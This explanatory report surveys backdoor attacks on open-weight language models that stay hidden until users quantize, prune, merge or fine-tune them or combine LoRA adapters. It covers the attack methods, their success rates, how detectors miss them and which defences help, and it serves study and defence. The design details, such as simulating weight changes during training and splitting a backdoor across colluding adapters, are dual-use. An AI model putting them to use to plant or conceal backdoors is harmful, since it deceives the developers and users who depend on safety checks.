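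A model so close to the boundary may also cross it for other reasons. Chen and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the attacked Llama model on 1,000 general instructions, and the backdoor stayed dormant, with under 1% compliance. Rounding the same model to 8 bits activated it. The quantized model complied with 92% of harmful requests with the trigger and 73% without it, so its safety training had largely stopped working. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen model on 200 examples of safe behaviour, as a defence, activated the backdoor before any merge, with 96% compliance. This run used a different model and a learning rate ten times higher than the first fine-tuning run, so the kind of training data may not explain the difference.

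Two detectors largely missed SMOKE in the released models but caught it after merging. BEAT measures how much an incoming request distorts the model's response to a known harmful probe. Its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a triggered request as more suspicious than an untriggered one) was 50–57% on the released models, little better than guessing, and 94–100% on the merged models. ConfGuard, which looks for unusually confident runs of text, found nothing before merging and performed well afterwards. Both methods examine live requests and answers, so whoever runs the merged model would have to keep them switched on.

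The best time for a repair depended on the method. Pruning the attacked Qwen model before merging, by setting the smallest 10% of its weights to zero, removed the backdoor from every later merge in the test. When the same pruning was done after a TIES merge, the attack still worked on 82% of triggered requests. Fine-tuning on safe behaviour worked better after merging, when it cut the attack's success rate to 3–25%, than before, when the attack still worked on 94–95% of triggered requests in the merged models. Pruning takes little compute and looks like a sensible precaution for anyone about to merge a stranger's model, but Chen and colleagues tried it on only one pair of models, and SMOKE's training was not designed to resist it.

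### Backdoors in shared adapters

A LoRA adapter for Llama-2-7B is about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model, so a stranger's adapter is easy to try. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor in an adapter that improves the model's programming, using poisoned examples equal to only 1–2% of the adapter's ordinary training data. With this adapter, the model mentioned one technology company in 85% of its answers to questions about another, up from 0%. It scored 19.4% on a programming benchmark, close to the 19.8% with the clean adapter and above the 17.4% with no adapter. When they put the same backdoor in a mathematics adapter, it appeared in 92.5% of answers.

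Combining adapters weakened this backdoor less than one might expect from model merging. Liu and colleagues added the two adapters' factors, so that the model computes with

*W* + (*B*₁ + *B*₂) × (*A*₁ + *A*₂)

Multiplying this out gives both adapters' corrections at full strength, plus two cross terms, *B*₁ × *A*₂ and *B*₂ × *A*₁, which were not present when either adapter was trained. With an infected mathematics adapter and a clean programming adapter, 80% of answers still contained the planted name. When the programming adapter was the infected one, 55% did. No coefficient shrinks the attacker's part here, which is probably why a backdoor can survive without BadMerging's precautions.

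The backdoor partly carried over to a different base model. On Llama-2-chat, a version of the model with safety training, the infected mathematics adapter inserted the name in 60% of answers and the programming adapter in 15%.

As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained another adapter on harmless answers to questions about the trigger topic and merged it with the infected mathematics adapter. This cut the rate from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling the training data lowered it further but didn't eliminate the backdoor. This defence also requires knowing the trigger in advance, and triggers are normally hard to discover. Deleting the adapter's changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each piece of text separately, works without knowing the trigger. It reduced the rate to 35% without lowering the mathematics score.

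That result suggests the backdoor and the useful skill are largely separate inside the adapter, which also helps attackers. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter that contained only the backdoor and merged it into a clean mathematics adapter without further training. The planted name appeared in 90% of answers, and the merged adapter scored 29.9% in mathematics, compared with 30.2% for the clean one.

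Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, showed how an attacker could infect adapters in bulk. The attacker trains one backdoor adapter for a popular base model, downloads many useful adapters that other people have published, merges the backdoor into each, and uploads the results. Each new infected adapter requires only a merge, and its useful skill gives people a reason to download it. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with adapters for commonsense reasoning, medical questions and programming. The researchers report that both the skills and the backdoors survived "to a reasonable level".

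An existing defence that merges in an adapter trained to reduce toxic output did not stop LoRATK. The attack keeps its backdoor in the feed-forward layers, so deleting the adapter's changes to those layers might work better, though it would also remove any useful skill stored there. But the LoRATK paper also presents a variant designed to evade a defence tailored to the attack, so a fixed rule about which layers' changes to delete may not help for long.

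Later work refined the attack on single adapters. *JailbreakLoRA* addresses the interference between harmful and useful training when an adapter has to learn several tasks. *When LoRA Betrays* applies the idea to image generators, where an infected adapter responded to a trigger word with the attacker's chosen picture 99.8% of the time.

In all these cases, at least one adapter contains a working backdoor that a tester could find by loading it and using the right trigger. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes an attack in which no single adapter contains a working backdoor. Each adapter looks harmless and plausibly useful when loaded alone, but when a user combines a particular set of them, the model stops refusing harmful requests. The attack needs no trigger or unusual prompt. Promptfoo, a security company, lists Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-2B as affected models in its database of attacks.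 Like TrojanMerge, the attack spreads the harmful change over several files, so inspecting each file separately misses it. It also has a similar practical weakness, since the attacker has to get the same user to load the whole set together.

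## Why do these attacks make open-weight models harder to check?

Most of the attacks described so far prepare a model for only one kind of change. A model built to turn harmful when quantized will probably stay harmless if the user prunes it instead. In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues at ETH Zurich largely removed that limit with *All-in-One*, an attack in which a single released model can turn harmful whether the user quantizes, prunes or merges it.

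### One model that reacts to many changes

The attacker trains the model to reduce a sum of losses, numbers that measure how far its behaviour is from what the attacker wants:

*total loss* = *benign loss*(*released weights*) + *k*₁ × *malicious loss*(*weights after change 1*) + *k*₂ × *malicious loss*(*weights after change 2*) + …

The first term keeps the released model well behaved. Each of the others makes the model harmful after one kind of change, and the factors *k* set how much each change counts. Running the real quantization or merging software at every training step wouldn't work, because there are too many methods and settings. Rounding also provides no useful gradient, since a slightly different weight usually rounds to the same value. Zhan and colleagues therefore imitate each change with a simple random alteration of the weights.

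The attack imitates quantization by adding noise in proportion to the typical size of each layer's weights. The rounding errors of four popular 4-bit methods follow nearly the same bell curve. It imitates pruning by setting the smallest weights to zero or dropping whole layers at random. It imitates merging by shrinking the attacker's task vector and adding noise in place of the unknown partner model. In the earlier merging example, the programming model's weight fell from 1.20 to 1.05. Halving the model's own task vector accounts for 0.10 of that drop, which an attacker can imitate directly. The other 0.05 comes from the mathematics model, and the attack substitutes noise for it.

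The researchers tested the attack on four language models with three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, mentioning McDonald's, and answering in Chinese when the prompt contains a trigger. They made a separate attacked model for each combination, then tested 13 different changes on each one. In 137 of the 156 cases, the changed model showed the behaviour at least 20% of the time, a low threshold that many results far exceeded. The table gives some of these higher results for Llama-3.1-8B. SparseGPT is a pruning method that also adjusts the remaining weights, and ShortGPT removes whole layers.

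| Change | Complies with harmful requests | Mentions the brand | Answers in Chinese, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| NF4, 4 bits | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 45% | 17% | 95% |
| GGUF Q4_K_M, 4 bits | 11% | 92% | 78% |
| Pruning the smallest 20% of weights | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| SparseGPT, 20% of weights | 83% | 15% | 71% |
| ShortGPT, three layers | 95% | 5% | 50% |
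| Merging by task arithmetic | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Merging by TIES | 97% | 46% | 97% |

The original Llama model complied with 7% of harmful requests, so the attacked one looked no worse before any change. However, the attack can reduce a model's general performance. Over five benchmarks, the Llama models with the first and third behaviours kept about 91% of the original's performance, while the brand-inserting one lost nothing on average. The model built to comply with harmful requests scored 51.8% on the HumanEval programming benchmark, down from 63.4% for the original. Anyone comparing the two would notice the drop, but might accept it in a model advertised for something other than programming.

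The results also depend on the user's settings, including the sample text that GPTQ needs. With C4, a collection of web text, the brand appeared in 16% of answers, but with three other collections it appeared in 82–95%. A tester who picked C4 would see a much weaker attack than most users would, even at the same number of bits.

Larger changes to the weights mostly activated the attack more reliably. The brand appeared in 3% of answers after GPTQ quantization to 8 bits, and in 99% after quantization to 3 bits. When the attacked model made up 20% of a merge, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 61% when it made up 80%. Dilution weakens SMOKE but helps this attack, because a smaller share moves the merged weights further from the released ones.

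Some changes that the training had not simulated also activated the backdoor in the brand-inserting Llama model. After five of six other compression methods, including three that replace weight matrices with low-rank approximations, the model inserted the brand in 96–99% of answers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text activated the backdoor within 100 steps, and the brand appeared in 71% of answers. Fine-tuning on programming examples did not activate it.

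A backdoor that many kinds of changes can activate might be easier to find, because a tester could apply two or three arbitrary changes and see whether the model's behaviour shifts. This test would often miss a more specialized attack. For example, when Zhan and colleagues reproduced an earlier quantization attack, it succeeded 96% of the time after NF4 quantization but 1% of the time after pruning.

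### Pruning and fine-tuning as triggers

Researchers have also built attacks for pruning and for fine-tuning. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained harmful behaviour into weights that pruning software usually keeps, then repaired the model using only weights that the software usually deletes, so that pruning would remove the repair. Before pruning, their modified Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of harmful requests, compared with 7% for the original model. After pruning removed the smallest 20% of its weights, it complied with 92%.

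Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, trained a model to become harmful after fine-tuning by simulating a short fine-tuning run at every step of the attack. As released, their Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3% of harmful requests. The researchers then imitated users' ordinary fine-tuning with four harmless datasets, after which the model complied with 56–95%. The same fine-tuning also raised the original model's compliance, but only to 11–43%. Inspecting the fine-tuning data would not reveal this attack, because the data is clean.

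### What existing checks can miss

To learn how a model will behave on users' machines, a hub would have to guess how users will change it, including details such as the sample text they use for GPTQ.

Checking becomes much harder when adapters can be combined, because attacks like Colluding LoRA are designed to appear only in combination. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to Lelle (2026) in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Just 1,000 adapters for one base model make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. At a minute per test, the pairs alone would take one machine almost a year.

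Scanning adapters one at a time can still catch ordinary backdoors. Lelle trained adapters that detect malicious prompts but label them harmless when a trigger is present, then tested two ways to find the infected adapters. The first runs each adapter on a set of short test phrases. It found every infected adapter when the phrases resembled the trigger and 83–87% when they did not, with no false alarms. The second examines only the adapter's weights. It was perfect on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, but on the 7-billion-weight version its AUROC fell to 0.65, not far above guessing. The test phrases worked on both models without new thresholds, so running adapters looks more promising for a hub than inspecting their weights, though it takes more compute.

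Malware scans and digital signatures are common security measures, but neither is designed to detect these backdoors. A malware scan looks for code that could harm the computer opening the file, and these attacks need no such code because the harm lies in ordinary weights. A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. However, an attacker can sign a malicious model too, and the signature no longer matches once a user has quantized or merged the model. A signature would still help investigators trace a harmful model to its publisher.

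Quantization can also interfere with backdoor detectors. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, ran five detectors on two small image classifiers with ordinary BadNets backdoors, which work both before and after quantization. At full precision, the detectors caught the backdoor in 2 of 10 tests, both times with Neural Cleanse. They caught it in none of the tests at 8 bits and in one at 4 bits. The backdoors still worked on 91–99.8% of triggered images.

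Those results are weaker evidence than they look. Four of the five detectors failed even at full precision, so the whole effect at 8 bits comes from Neural Cleanse missing the backdoors in two models. Neural Cleanse looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, but at 8 bits it returned the same trigger size, 27.9, for every class. Pandey and Ye think that rounding distorted the search, but identical values could also mean that the 8-bit software gave the search no usable gradients. If so, a tester could store the rounded weights at ordinary precision and search those instead. Pandey and Ye's 4-bit test worked this way, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. It missed the backdoor in the other model, but rounding had cut that model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

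One recommendation is to run detectors before quantization and also test the exact version that will be used. Both steps are necessary because detectors work best at full precision, but a quantization-conditioned backdoor may not be detectable at that precision.

A mathematical guarantee could in principle replace some testing. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* derives a limit below which a change to a classifier's weights cannot alter its answer. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If *L* is the most that the scores can move per unit of change in the weights, the answer for that input stays the same as long as

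*size of the weight change* < *margin* / (√2 × *L*)

With a margin of 2 and an *L* of 10, any change smaller than about 0.14 is safe. But each margin applies to only one input, so the guarantee is hard to use for a whole language model. A tester would need to cover every input that matters, including those with a trigger nobody has found yet.

### Who makes the version that people run?

Many people download models that someone else has already quantized. Exact numbers are hard to get. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models in total, but *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no single standard flag for the quantized ones, so it searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's mid-year report, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published 54.

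Third-party copies of a model can get more downloads than the original. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a group of merged language models whose official files had about 33,000 downloads by April 2026. Third-party copies had about 64,000, including about 46,000 for one account's GGUF conversions.

Other developers then build on the copies. According to the Hugging Face report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derived models is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds. Lelle's experiments on adapter backdoors started from Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from the original. Records are often poor by then. Laufer and colleagues found a model card, the hub's standard documentation, for only 67% of models, and the cards tend to get shorter with each generation.

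A user who downloads a quantized copy has to trust its publisher as well as the original developer, since either could add a backdoor. But the copy is easier to check than a model that each user will quantize differently, because a tester can run the same file that users run. One test then covers everyone who downloads the file and leaves it unchanged.

According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of the hub's model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 repositories, a large but plausible number to test automatically. Models with under a billion weights make up most of the count, so a hub would need a separate list for large language models.

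The same concentration of downloads is an obstacle for attackers. Over 85% of models have fewer than 200 total downloads, and an unknown publisher's model will most likely be one of them. An attacker would need a model that people want, or one that a popular publisher converts or merges. Good benchmark or safety scores would help, and several of the attacked models have them. Researchers built the attacked models in these experiments, so the success rates don't show how often anyone tries this on a public hub. A lack of reported cases wouldn't be very reassuring either, because the released files are designed to look clean.

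### Testing the version that runs

The most direct safeguard is to repeat the safety tests after every change, on the exact file that will be used. Zhan and colleagues recommend this, and it should often work against attacks without a trigger. The Llama model they attacked complied with 6% of 300 harmful requests as released and 76% after NF4 quantization, and even a much smaller test would reveal that difference. Users who can't run such tests could apply a repair such as added noise or ReQOR, but these protect only against attacks that exploit quantization.

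Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because models without a backdoor also become less safe when users compress them. In pruning experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 7% of harmful requests before pruning and 29% after pruning at one of the harsher settings. A tester would therefore need to make the same change to a trusted model and compare the results. The tests must also cover the behaviour the attacker planted. A model that inserts a brand name could pass every test of harmful requests, although a reader might spot the name in a few dozen ordinary answers.

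Triggers are still the main obstacle to checking these models. After NF4 quantization, the Llama model with the third behaviour answered in Chinese 95% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. A tester who examined the quantized model but did not know the trigger would have seen normal behaviour.
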